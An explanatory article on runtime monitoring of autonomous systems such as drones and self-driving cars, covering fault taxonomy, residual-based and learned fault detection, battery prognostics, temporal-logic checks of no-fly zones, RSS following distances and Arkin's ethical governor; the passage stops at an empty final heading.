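# Monitoring hardware faults and unsafe decisions together in autonomous systems

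## Hardware faults, unsafe decisions and runtime monitors

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for at least part of the time it operates. Examples include self-driving cars, pilotless aircraft, warehouse robots and software agents. Its sensors, motors, memory chips or processors can break or wear out, and it can choose actions that are dangerous, illegal or ethically unacceptable. Separate professions build the tools to detect these two kinds of problem, and the tools seldom exchange information.

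A hardware fault is a defect or disturbance in a physical part, and degradation is the gradual loss of a part's performance before it fails. An unsafe decision is a choice of action that creates unacceptable risk or breaks a legal or ethical rule, whatever its cause. A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when a stated condition is not met. Runtime enforcement blocks or replaces actions that would break a rule.

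Suppose a surveillance drone flies out to watch a wildfire about 70 km from its base. Its fuel pump is wearing out, and the shortest way home crosses a no-fly zone. This example combines two simulations by Khan and Yairi (2025), whose paper *Trustworthy Autonomy through Ethics-Aware Integrity Monitoring* proposes a joint design for health and ethics monitoring. The 70 km distance and the failing pump come from one simulation, and the no-fly zone comes from another with a swarm of ten drones. Combining the two hazards in one flight makes it easier to see how they interact.

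### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

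In the drone, wear inside the pump is the fault. At low power the pump still delivers enough fuel, so the fault is dormant. A climb needs more fuel than the worn pump can supply, which activates the fault, and the resulting drop in fuel-line pressure is the error. If the engine loses power as a result, the propulsion system has failed. The same sequence can then be traced in the whole aircraft, because a component's failure counts as a fault in the system that contains it. The engine's loss of power is a fault in the aircraft, the loss of height is an error, and the aircraft fails when it can no longer do its job.

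Many errors never get that far. The system may never use the corrupted part of its state, fresh data may overwrite it, or a spare component may make up for it. But Avižienis and colleagues point out that spare components can also hide a steady and eventually fatal loss of protection. A drone with two pumps might fly for weeks on one, and nobody would know unless something checked each pump separately.

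Computer hardware follows the same chain. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping language model training running through hardware faults, explains that an error that reaches a running program can have no effect, crash or freeze the program, or cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result with no error signal.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault is temporary. For example, a cosmic ray can strike a memory cell and change a stored 0 to a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. The chip suffers no lasting damage, and the next write to that cell restores a correct value. *CHAOS* (2026) uses this example to introduce a tool for fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults in a test. A permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs or replaces the part. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on defective processors, classes manufacturing defects, wear and design bugs as permanent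 faults, and the drone's worn pump is also one.

An intermittent fault comes and goes. Some flaws in graphics processors, the chips on which language models train, appear only at certain voltages or clock speeds, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). A cracked joint in the drone's GPS antenna that opens only under engine vibration would also be intermittent, and a mechanic who tested it on a bench would find nothing wrong. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient physical faults and design bugs that are hard to reproduce.) The type of fault matters for the response because repeating a calculation can correct the effect of a bit flip but can't fix a worn pump.

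An unsafe decision is a failure of the part of the system that chooses actions. Its possible causes include hardware faults and bad specifications. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, so a system can fail even when it meets its written requirements. They acknowledge that such failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may require human judgment to identify. For example, if the requirements omit a no-fly zone, a planner that follows them perfectly could still fly through it.

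### Three standards for a decision

A decision can fail on physical safety, on law, or on ethics beyond the law. The drone fails on physical safety if it stays over the fire so long that the pump cannot last the flight home, because it may come down on a road or start a second fire. It fails on law if it enters the no-fly zone, even if the airspace is empty and no one is harmed. It fails on ethics if it spends an hour filming families in an evacuation camp when a slightly wider orbit would have shown the fire just as well, even if it flies safely and follows every regulation.

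Goebel, Smith and Bajwa (2019), in *Ethics in Prognostics and Health Management*, treat laws as the minimum ethical standards a society has agreed on. Khan and Yairi also distinguish legal compliance from ethical behavior, using the example of an emergency landing. An aircraft might meet every airworthiness standard and still repeatedly favor its passengers over people on the ground.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between hard ethics, which limits what a system may do, and soft ethics, which concerns the choices left open within those limits. One of its examples is the trade-off between privacy and personalization. Several courses of action may be defensible within the limits, and regulation alone cannot determine which to take. This makes it difficult to build a monitor for soft ethics. A program can test whether a route crosses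 a no-fly zone because the zone has a boundary on a map, but no similar boundary defines how much filming of an evacuation camp is too much.

The standards can also conflict. When the pump is close to failure, the safest route home may cut across the corner of the no-fly zone.

### Sound or faulty hardware, acceptable or unsafe decisions

The condition of the hardware and the quality of the decision can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

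| | Acceptable decision | Unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound hardware** | Pump and sensors work; the drone films the fire and flies home around the no-fly zone. | Pump and sensors work; the drone crosses the no-fly zone to save time. |
| **Faulty hardware** | The pump is worn; the drone cuts the mission short and flies home by a legal route while it still has a margin. | The pump is worn; the drone goes on filming past the point from which it can return. |

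A monitor that checks only for hardware faults will miss an unsafe decision carried out by working hardware, such as a drone in perfect repair crossing restricted airspace. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) explain that older safety methods dealt mainly with malfunctions caused by random hardware failures or by design faults such as software bugs. Systems that perceive and plan for themselves require a wider search for causes, because they work in surroundings that nobody can specify completely. Rueß and Burton attribute a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car, none of which is a hardware fault.

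Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, who built a health monitor for a NASA drone, note in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2013) that a working sensor can trigger a software fault when the aircraft operates in an unexpected environment. They mention the F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line in 2007, when a software failure in the navigation system also brought down communications.

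Damaged hardware can still do useful work. Avižienis and colleagues say a system is in a degraded mode when it has lost some of its functions but still offers others. In a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list responses ranging from a brief course correction, through reduced speed and capability, to a return to the starting point. Landing a drone at the first sign of wear would often be a poor decision, because the fire crews would lose their view of the fire and the nearest ground might be a worse place to land than the runway.

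However, the condition of the hardware affects which decisions are acceptable. An orbit 70 km from base may be reasonable with a new pump but reckless with a worn one, so checking the route alone would not distinguish the two cases.

### What a monitor reads and compares

A monitor compares what it reads with a reference. It may read sensor values, the software's internal state, or an action that the software has proposed but not yet carried out. The simplest reference is a fixed limit, such as the red line on a gauge. Other references include a second sensor's reading, a model's prediction, and a rule about what must happen by when.

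Schumann and colleagues used several of these on the NASA Swift, an electric aircraft with a 13-meter wingspan, and they sorted its requirements into three groups:

- Value checks ask whether a number is plausible or safe. The current from the battery, for instance, must not exceed 50 amperes for more than 60 seconds, or the battery may overheat.
- Relationships compare readings that ought to agree. Altitude by GPS should track altitude by air pressure, and an aircraft in flight should show an airspeed above its stall speed.
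- Flight rules come from regulators or from the mission. One requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within five minutes of takeoff.

The same kind of monitor therefore covered a battery and a rule of flight. This worked because the rules had numbers in them.

Bloomfield and colleagues classify monitors for machine-learning components (software that learns its behavior from data) by what the monitors check. An environment monitor checks for conditions in which the component is known to perform badly, such as bad weather. A health monitor checks the component's internal state for signs of trouble. A behavior monitor checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds. "Health" here refers to the learned software, whereas an engineer who maintains the drone would use the word for the condition of the pump.

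### Why the threshold is a compromise

Most monitors reduce a measurement to a yes or no, using a threshold that someone has to choose. Avižienis and colleagues observe that a detector can itself fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by raising no alarm when a function has been lost. Moving the threshold makes one of these failures less common and the other more common.

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a healthy pump's fuel pressure readings follow a bell curve around the expected pressure, with a standard deviation of 10 kilopascals. A worn pump's readings average 30 kilopascals lower, with the same scatter.

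| Alarm when a reading is below the expected pressure by more than | Healthy pump: readings that raise a false alarm | Worn pump: readings that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kPa | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 15 kPa | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 kPa | 2.3% | 15.9% |

No row is inherently best. Both error rates fall together only if the monitor gets better information. Averaging four independent readings would halve the scatter, and an alarm at 15 kilopascals would then err in about 0.13% of cases in each direction, but the averaging would cause a short delay. In an example of their design, Schumann and colleagues similarly use a smoothing filter to remove sensor noise before the monitor tests the signal.

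Rules that sound absolute also need a threshold. A drone's position estimate has some error, so a monitor enforcing "never enter the no-fly zone" has to raise the alarm at some distance outside the boundary. A wider margin prevents more incursions but also rules out more harmless routes.

How to weigh the two errors depends on the consequences of each. Khan and Yairi warn that false alarms could abort missions that would have gone well, and that an oversensitive ethics check could intervene needlessly. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a guard that is too sensitive can make the wider system unsafe, as can one that is not sensitive enough, so the most sensitive setting should not be assumed to be the most cautious. Goebel and colleagues discuss the logic that decides when to abort a rocket launch. Choosing its error rates means weighing an acceptable loss of life against economic loss, which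 they call an ethical matter. The drone monitor in Khan and Yairi's simulation issues a warning when the estimated probability of pump failure reaches 50% and a critical alert at 80%. Choosing these thresholds is also an ethical matter, because the physics of the pump does not determine them.

### Two fields that grew up apart

Prognostics and health management (PHM) is the engineering field that detects faults, diagnoses them and forecasts failure. *Rethinking System Health Management* (Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes how the field developed. Human operators once did both the monitoring and the planning. Engineers then automated the two jobs separately, using alarms, diagnosis and failure prediction for monitoring, and control and scheduling for planning. The usual aim of health management became to preserve a system's ability to function as intended, while others decided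 what the intended function should be.

Research on machine ethics started from moral principles, fairness measures and audits. Khan and Yairi observe that most of its checking still happens offline and after the event. Some checking has since moved to runtime. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a subsystem that enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while the machine runs. Goebel and colleagues brought ethics into health engineering in 2019, though mainly as duties for the engineers who build the tools.

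In October 2025, Khan and Yairi wrote that health and ethics monitoring run independently and that researchers rarely study a notion of system health that includes both. The Swift monitor shows that the two were never completely separate where the law sets a numerical limit, but the gap is wider for ethics beyond the law. According to Khan and Yairi, a health monitor may detect that a sensor is degrading without detecting that the decision software is compensating for it in an unsafe way. An ethics monitor may flag a decision without detecting that failing hardware caused it. If the drone turned toward the no-fly zone because its GPS had drifted, an ethics monitor could stop the turn, but the drone would still be navigating with the faulty receiver.

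## Detecting and forecasting physical degradation

A residual is a sensor reading minus the value a model predicts. On a healthy machine it stays near zero, apart from noise and small errors in the model.

Hogge, Bole and colleagues, in *Verification of Prognostic Algorithms to Predict Remaining Flying Time*, describe tests on an electric aircraft at NASA's Langley Research Center. They anchored the aircraft, a one-third-scale copy of an aerobatic two-seater, inside a test chamber and ran the propeller until the batteries fell to a set limit. All the current that leaves the batteries should reach the motors, so the model is simply that the two currents are equal, and the residual is:

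r = battery current − motor current

In some runs the team imitated a fault by connecting a resistor across the batteries, without giving the software the timing. In one run a 5.5-ohm resistor came on after five minutes. At the aircraft's roughly 40 volts, it would have drawn about 7 amperes that never reached the motors. The detector raises an alarm when the size of r exceeds a threshold T.

### Estimating what no sensor reads

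That residual was easy to compute because the aircraft had current sensors at both ends of the circuit. No sensor reads the charge left in a battery. It depends on the battery's age, its temperature and the current it supplies, and Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury, in *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft*, explain that this makes a simple gauge impossible. Software has to infer the charge from other readings with a state-space model, which in slightly simplified form is a pair of equations:

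x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), v(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), u(k), n(k))

Here k counts time steps, x is the hidden state, u is the input (what the machine is doing), and y is what the sensors should read. The terms v and n are random disturbances to the process and the measurement. The first equation describes how the state changes between steps, and the second describes how y depends on the state. In the Langley tests, x was the charge held in three parts of a simple circuit that modeled the battery, u was the current, and y was the voltage at the terminals.

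A Kalman filter runs these equations alongside the real battery. At each step it predicts the state, works out the voltage that state implies, and compares this with the measured voltage. It then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual:

new estimate = prediction + K × residual

In the simplest case, where a sensor reads the state directly, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model predicts a charge of 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sensor reads 50% with a standard deviation of 6. Then K is 9 / (9 + 36), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 58%. The estimate moves only a fifth of the way toward the reading because the reading is less reliable than the prediction. Its standard deviation is about 2.7 points, smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading.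 Battery equations are nonlinear, so Hogge's team used a variant called the unscented Kalman filter, which passes a few chosen sample states through the equations to estimate how the uncertainty spreads.

The filter's estimates depend on the model inside it. Battery capacity shrinks with age, and when the team resumed testing in 2015 after a year's gap, its old measurements overstated the capacity and the alarm times became more scattered. The team then decided to remeasure capacity after every ten recharges. It had also found coding errors in the monitor. The input current was off by one time step in two places, and a temperature routine was running before it was ready for use. Before the team fixed these errors, the onboard charge estimate was a third too conservative.

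### Learning what normal looks like

Some signals, such as the sound of a propeller, are hard to describe with equations. For these, engineers can train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then rebuilds the input from it. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of helicopter engines, describes the usual method. Engineers train the network only on data from healthy operation, so it learns to rebuild healthy readings well. In service, the network rebuilds each new set of readings x as x̂. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, such as the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. This error is still a residual, but it is computed with a learned model instead of a physical one.

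An engineer can also set the threshold from healthy data alone, for example at the score that only 1% of healthy readings exceed. A more refined score, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how the errors of different sensors normally vary together. If the errors for oil temperature and oil pressure usually rise together, a high error in one and a low error in the other is suspicious even when each is ordinary by itself.

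With this approach, a high score only means the readings are unusual. A drone in a steep climb sounds different from one that is hovering, and a network trained mostly on hovering may flag the climb as a fault. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) cites earlier studies in which modeling known sources of variation improved the detectors.

### Which part, and what is wrong with it

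An alarm does not by itself identify the faulty part. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which presents a dataset of drone anomalies, notes that an autonomous system must identify a fault before it can choose a suitable recovery maneuver. Balaban, Johnson and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Unifying System Health Management and Automated Decision Making*, describe the typical result of diagnosis as a set of fault descriptors. Each specifies a component, how it is failing, and parameters such as severity. Some systems add a probability.

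One way to tell faults apart is to look at several residuals together. In the wildfire drone, a low fuel-pressure reading has at least three possible explanations, and two further comparisons can separate them:

| Fault | Fuel pressure | Engine power in a climb | Fuel left in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | Below model | Below model | As expected |
| Leak after the pump | Below model | Below model | Falling too fast |
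| Faulty pressure sensor | Below model | As expected | As expected |

Diagnosis was easier in the Langley tests because the engineers knew what kind of fault to expect. The software estimated the resistance by dividing the battery voltage by the stray current. It then took the median of these noisy estimates, which quickly settled near the true value of 5.5 ohms.

According to research reviewed in *UAV-SEAD*, stuck and drifting sensors are particularly difficult to detect. In level flight, an altimeter stuck at the correct height gives exactly the reading a model would predict.

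### Forecasting the time that remains

Remaining useful life is the time from a forecast until the system's state first crosses a stated limit. If the forecast is made at step kP, and kE is the first step at or after kP when the state is unacceptable, the remaining useful life is kE − kP. The limit can be set short of breakdown. For the Langley aircraft it was a charge of 30%, which left enough energy for two aborted landings.

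The forecast began with the filter's estimate of the present charge. The software converted the flight plan, for example three minutes at 23 meters per second followed by two at 25, into a demand for motor power, allowing 30% either way for wind and piloting. It then ran the battery model forward until the model reached the limit, which gave a shortest, a middle and a longest remaining time. When the software detected the stray load, it added the load to the forecast, and the predicted remaining time dropped immediately.

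Hogge and colleagues used the forecast to trigger a warning two minutes before the limit. They set two requirements, each to be met in at least 90% of runs: the alarm had to come at least two minutes before the limit, and no more than three minutes before it. Over 36 runs, the alarm was late once and early 13 times, so the system met the first requirement but clearly failed the second. The team had deliberately tuned the system to favor early alarms because late ones endanger the aircraft. An early alarm mostly wastes flying time, though it also means more flights for the same work, and each extra takeoff and landing carries some risk. Estimates of the charge at the end of each run were much better, with 140 of 144 within the 5% tolerance. The forecasts were worst in the last eight runs, and the team suspected aging batteries.

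### Accuracy improves as time runs out

Even a good forecast may come too late to be useful. Balaban and colleagues show this with a hypothetical part whose health starts at 1 and normally falls by 0.05 per time step. A simple model predicts failure after 1 / 0.05 = 20 steps. A second model includes a 20% chance, at each step, that health falls twice as fast. The average fall is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06 per step, so this model predicts failure after about 16.7 steps. They treat the difference between the two forecasts, here about 3.3 steps, as the uncertainty and require it to be no more than one step.

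| Health left | Simple forecast | Forecast with fast steps | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20 steps | 16.7 steps | 3.3 steps |
| 0.30 | 6 steps | 5 steps | 1 step |
| 0.25 | 5 steps | 4.2 steps | 0.83 steps |

The forecasts therefore agree closely enough only after 70% of the health is lost. Whether the remaining time is enough depends on the length of a step. If a step is one second, there is time for an emergency response but not for a repair. On a crewed rocket, a fixed pressure limit will trigger the abort when pressure builds in the fuel tank, and it makes no difference whether the tank would have burst in 10 seconds or 12. But a forecast that a bridge will fail in three years, give or take one, is still useful.

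The 3.3-step gap in this example is an unusual measure of uncertainty because it is the error an engineer would make by ignoring the fast steps altogether. An engineer who knew about them would forecast 16.7 steps from the start. If the steps are independent, the actual failure time would vary around that forecast with a standard deviation of about 1.4 steps. That spread also shrinks only as the part wears out, so the difficulty remains, but it is milder than the gap suggests.

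In practice, the probabilities are hard to obtain. Operators rarely run equipment until it fails in normal use, so engineers age parts artificially with heat or high voltage. Balaban and colleagues doubt that the results always apply to ordinary wear. In *Criticality of Prognostics in the Operations of Autonomous Aircraft*, Vachtsevanos and Rajamani (2023) also list scarce data and uncertainty among the obstacles, but they think forecasting could be essential for autonomous aircraft and report that regulators are increasingly open to it.

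### When the machine's own actions change its wear

A drone's fuel pump wears faster in hard climbs, and the drone chooses whether to climb. For systems like this, Balaban and colleagues argue that forecasting a time of failure is "no longer meaningful", because the forecast depends on actions the system has not yet chosen. A forecaster can assume a fixed plan, which may soon be out of date, or average over random actions, including some that no sensible planner would take. Repeating the forecast after every action may not help, because the system may already be committed to a bad route.

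In one example, a lunar rover with 1,100 watt-hours of charge has to get around a crater in darkness. The left route has two stretches of the same terrain and uses 1,200 watt-hours with probability 0.4 or 600 with probability 0.6, an average of 840. On the right, the first stretch uses 600 or 300 with equal probability. The rover can then continue over the same terrain, using the same amount again, or take an easy detour that uses 400.

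A forecaster that assumes a random choice at the detour gets four equally likely totals for the right-hand route of 1,200, 600, 1,000 and 700 watt-hours. These average 875, so it sends the rover left. A planner accounts for the rover seeing the terrain before it reaches the detour. The rover will take the detour if the ground is difficult (1,000 watt-hours in total) and go straight on if it is not (600), so the average is 800 and the planner sends it right. If the ground is difficult on both sides, the rover that went left stops 100 watt-hours short, while the one that went right arrives with 100 to spare.

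The example shows that a forecast can undervalue a route by ignoring choices the machine will make later. It is a weaker argument against forecasting in general, because this forecaster compares average energy use, which is a poor guide when the danger is running out of energy. In the same example, the chance of needing more than 1,100 watt-hours is 40% on the left-hand route and 25% on the right-hand route, even if the rover chooses at random at the detour. A forecaster that compared the chances of failure would also have chosen the right-hand route, though it would have overstated the risk there, which is zero if the rover chooses sensibly.

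When a forecast depends on an assumed plan, engineers can make a separate forecast for each plan under consideration. Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury simulated an electric aircraft that could fly over a mountain, go around it fast, or go around it slowly. They required the battery to have 3,000 seconds of life left at the destination. At takeoff all three options looked possible, although going around fast was risky. After 400 seconds, just before the aircraft had to choose, the updated forecasts showed that only the slow route was safe. Extrapolating from the current rate of power use would not have revealed this in time.

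Slides from NASA describe a drone that predicts when its battery will run out, plans a route based on its scientific objectives, and replans if the prediction changes. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) models an inspection drone that looks only one task ahead. Before each task, it predicts how much charge would remain afterward and returns to recharge if that would be too little.

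Balaban and colleagues point out that if a forecast based on one plan leads the health system to change an action, the forecast no longer applies and a new plan has to be computed. NASA flight tests give some support to this concern, because their forecast was reliable only if the pilot kept roughly to the actions it assumed. Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach describe the tests in *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*. The pilot flew the same timed airspeed profile each time. After the two-minute warning, the test rules advised the pilot not to climb, partly because pilots had varied so much in the maneuvers they chose just before landing.

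Balaban and colleagues correctly argue that "the pump has 40 minutes left" has no definite meaning for a drone that may either climb or glide. Their opponents rightly point out that the forecast becomes definite once it specifies a route, and that comparing forecasts for different routes can rule out a dangerous one. The word "meaningless" overstates the disagreement, since Balaban and colleagues also want a model of wear, provided that it gives the effect of each action in each state. A handful of forecasts for fixed plans still omits the value of deciding later, as the rover does at the detour. Balaban and colleagues would capture that value by merging health management with planning.

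### Drone results from 2026

Khan and Yairi wrote in 2025 that most aircraft and drones already carry real-time health monitoring that can adapt a mission to the system's condition. Recent experiments have tested how well the underlying methods work on small drones.

Khushiyant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, used statistical tests from particle physics to detect damaged propeller blades. The main data came from 18 real flights of a six-rotor drone with 5% or 10% blade damage, and each flight in turn was used to test a model fitted to the others. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the method detected 93% of significant damage and 81% of subtle damage. It scored a damaged case above a healthy one about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for an autoencoder. It also estimated how severe the damage was and which motor it affected, with a range of uncertainty.

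With a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor that made an independent judgment every second would raise three false alarms a minute, which would be a nuisance in service. Khushiyant also combined the evidence over whole flights. This caught every fault and gave an overall accuracy of 94%, which for 18 flights would correspond to one healthy flight wrongly flagged.

*Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much capacity drone batteries had lost. The researchers ran 631 flight experiments on eight batteries of two sizes, turned the voltage, current and throttle records into images, and passed these to a network already trained on ordinary photographs. On one battery kept out of the training data, the average error was 2.26% when the network had first been trained on the other battery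 size and 3.47% when it had not. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained for comparison had an error of 9.22%.

These errors look small partly because battery capacity varies so little. The team retired a battery when its capacity fell to 80% of the original or a cell failed, so capacity ranges over only about 20 percentage points. If it declined evenly, a constant guess of 90% would be off by about 5 points on average. The best model beats that comfortably, but the transformer does not. Testing on a single battery also provides little evidence of how the method would perform on other brands or in cold weather.

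Test conditions also limit the other drone results. According to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026), many recent studies still rely on simulation, and most real-flight tests involve hovering or short missions under controlled conditions. These tests are less demanding than a long flight over a wildfire in gusts and smoke.

### Harm without a fault

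Methods for detecting and forecasting physical degradation cannot detect an unsafe decision carried out by working hardware, even with better data. For example, if a wildfire drone with a new fuel pump films an evacuation camp, its fuel pressure still matches the model, the autoencoder reconstructs the engine sound almost perfectly, and the forecast shows ample time to fly home. Changing the alarm thresholds would not help, because none of these signals contain information about the people below.

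Forecasts that compare plans do examine decisions, but they have the same limitation because they cover only the risk to the hardware. In the mountain simulation, the slow route was the only one safe for the battery. That would still have been true if the route had endangered people by passing low over a crowded beach.

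## Checking decisions against legal and ethical rules

To detect an unsafe decision, a monitor needs a rule stated in terms of things the machine can measure or infer. A boundary on a map is almost in that form already. Translating "keep a safe distance" requires a physical model, and before anyone can translate "treat the patient with respect", people must agree on what respect requires in each situation.

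### The no-fly zone in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. One version, signal temporal logic, works on continuous measurements such as position and speed. *SpecGuard* (2024), a paper on helping robotic vehicles recover from physical attacks, uses two operators from this logic. G ("always") requires a condition to hold throughout the mission, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at least once within a stated interval.

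Let d(t) be the wildfire drone's distance from the edge of the no-fly zone at time t, counted as positive outside the zone and negative inside it. "Never enter the no-fly zone" then becomes:

G (d(t) > 0)

The takeoff rule for NASA's Swift aircraft would use F with an interval of 0 to 5 minutes and the condition "altitude ≥ 600 feet".

A monitor can also calculate how close the drone has come to breaking the rule. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs via STL-Aware Adaptive Fusion* (2026) uses a robustness value, which is the margin by which an estimated flight path satisfies a rule. For an "always" rule, this is the smallest margin at any moment. If the drone's successive distances from the zone are 400, 250, 120 and 180 meters, the robustness is 120 meters. A negative value would mean the drone had entered the zone.

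A monitor can detect a violation from a single position inside a prohibited zone, but it cannot confirm during a flight that the aircraft will never enter. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) explains that runtime checking covers only the behavior it observes, which is typically just the beginning of a run that could continue indefinitely. An alarm at the moment of entry also comes too late to prevent the violation. The monitor in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) therefore calculates the distance to each side of the boundary and estimates the time until the aircraft would cross it. For example, a drone 120 meters from the boundary and approaching it at 15 meters per second has 8 seconds to turn.

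These calculations are light enough for a flight computer. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes monitoring research drones at the German Aerospace Center with Lola, a language that turns streams of sensor readings into streams of checks. A Lola monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory if its rules do not depend on values indefinitely far in the future. This limit mattered because the monitor ran on the same hardware as the flight controls.

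A sample boundary monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) takes in the GPS receiver's reported accuracy as well as its position and speed. With the accuracy figure, a monitor could widen its safety margin for position error only when the position is uncertain.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their rule for two cars in one lane assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less sharply. The minimum safe gap is:

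d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d_min | Smallest safe gap between the two cars | to be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Longest time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
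| b_r | Braking that the rear car will at least achieve | 6 m/s² |
| b_f | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the rear car covers 10 meters at its original speed and another 0.25 meters because it is accelerating. It is then traveling at 21 m/s and needs 441 / 12 = 36.75 meters to stop. The front car stops in 400 / 16 = 25 meters. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22.0 meters. (The "max" in the formula prevents a negative answer when the front car is much faster.)

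The calculation compares only where the two cars stop, so it needs an argument that they cannot collide earlier. In the worst case, the front car always slows down more sharply than the rear car until the front car stops. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that this is useful in practice because the car can assess future safety by checking a condition on current quantities.

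When the gap becomes too small, RSS gives the rear car the response time ρ to react, then requires it to brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A monitor can therefore use the formula to detect an unsafe gap and enforce the braking rule in response.

Formal rules can contain mistakes. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that someone at a car-parts company had noticed in the original derivation. Hasuo's later proof gives the formula above. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to prove that cars that obey the rule do not collide along the direction of travel.

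These proofs don't establish whether the inputs are realistic. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 meters, the safe gap rises to 27 meters, and a car that kept a gap of 22 meters would hit it. Assuming ever harder braking would eventually mean treating the car ahead as stationary. The gap in the example would then be 47 meters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. Hasuo gives sample values that include a faster response of 0.3 seconds but gentler braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car, which require a gap of about 34 meters at 20 m/s.

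Choosing among such values means deciding how much risk to accept to let more traffic through, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as obligations and permissions, adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

A car that follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can still be hit by other drivers, for example when it is boxed in on a highway, so the rules are meant only to keep the car from causing a crash. Hasuo suggests that the same rules could help settle liability, because a driver who broke them would be responsible.

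The formula leaves out hardware faults. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which concerns failures of hardware and software, from nominal safety, which concerns whether decisions are safe when everything works. RSS covers only nominal safety. The 22-meter distance is based on brakes that can slow the car at 6 m/s², which worn brakes may not do.

### The ethical governor

One form of runtime enforcement is an action filter, which checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an early one in 2009, for armed military robots. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within set limits. It sits between the software that chooses actions and the machinery that executes them, and it handles a proposed attack in four steps:

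1. It converts sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of the mission. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one rule of the mission requires an attack. If none does, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination expected to do the least unintended harm. If that harm is still too great for the military importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

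The group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might still have died.

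Much of the moral judgment in the taxi case came from people. The governor accepted the possible deaths because a table, with values the group described as hypothetical, permitted limited harm for a target of that importance. The design also assumed that the robot could distinguish soldiers from civilians and report how certain it was. If the robot misidentified a civilian as a soldier, the governor would apply its rules correctly to false information.

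Arkin said in an interview with Robohub that the same framework could work for service robots. By then, his group had developed an "intervening" ethical governor for a health care robot that helps manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver.

### Rules with "unless"

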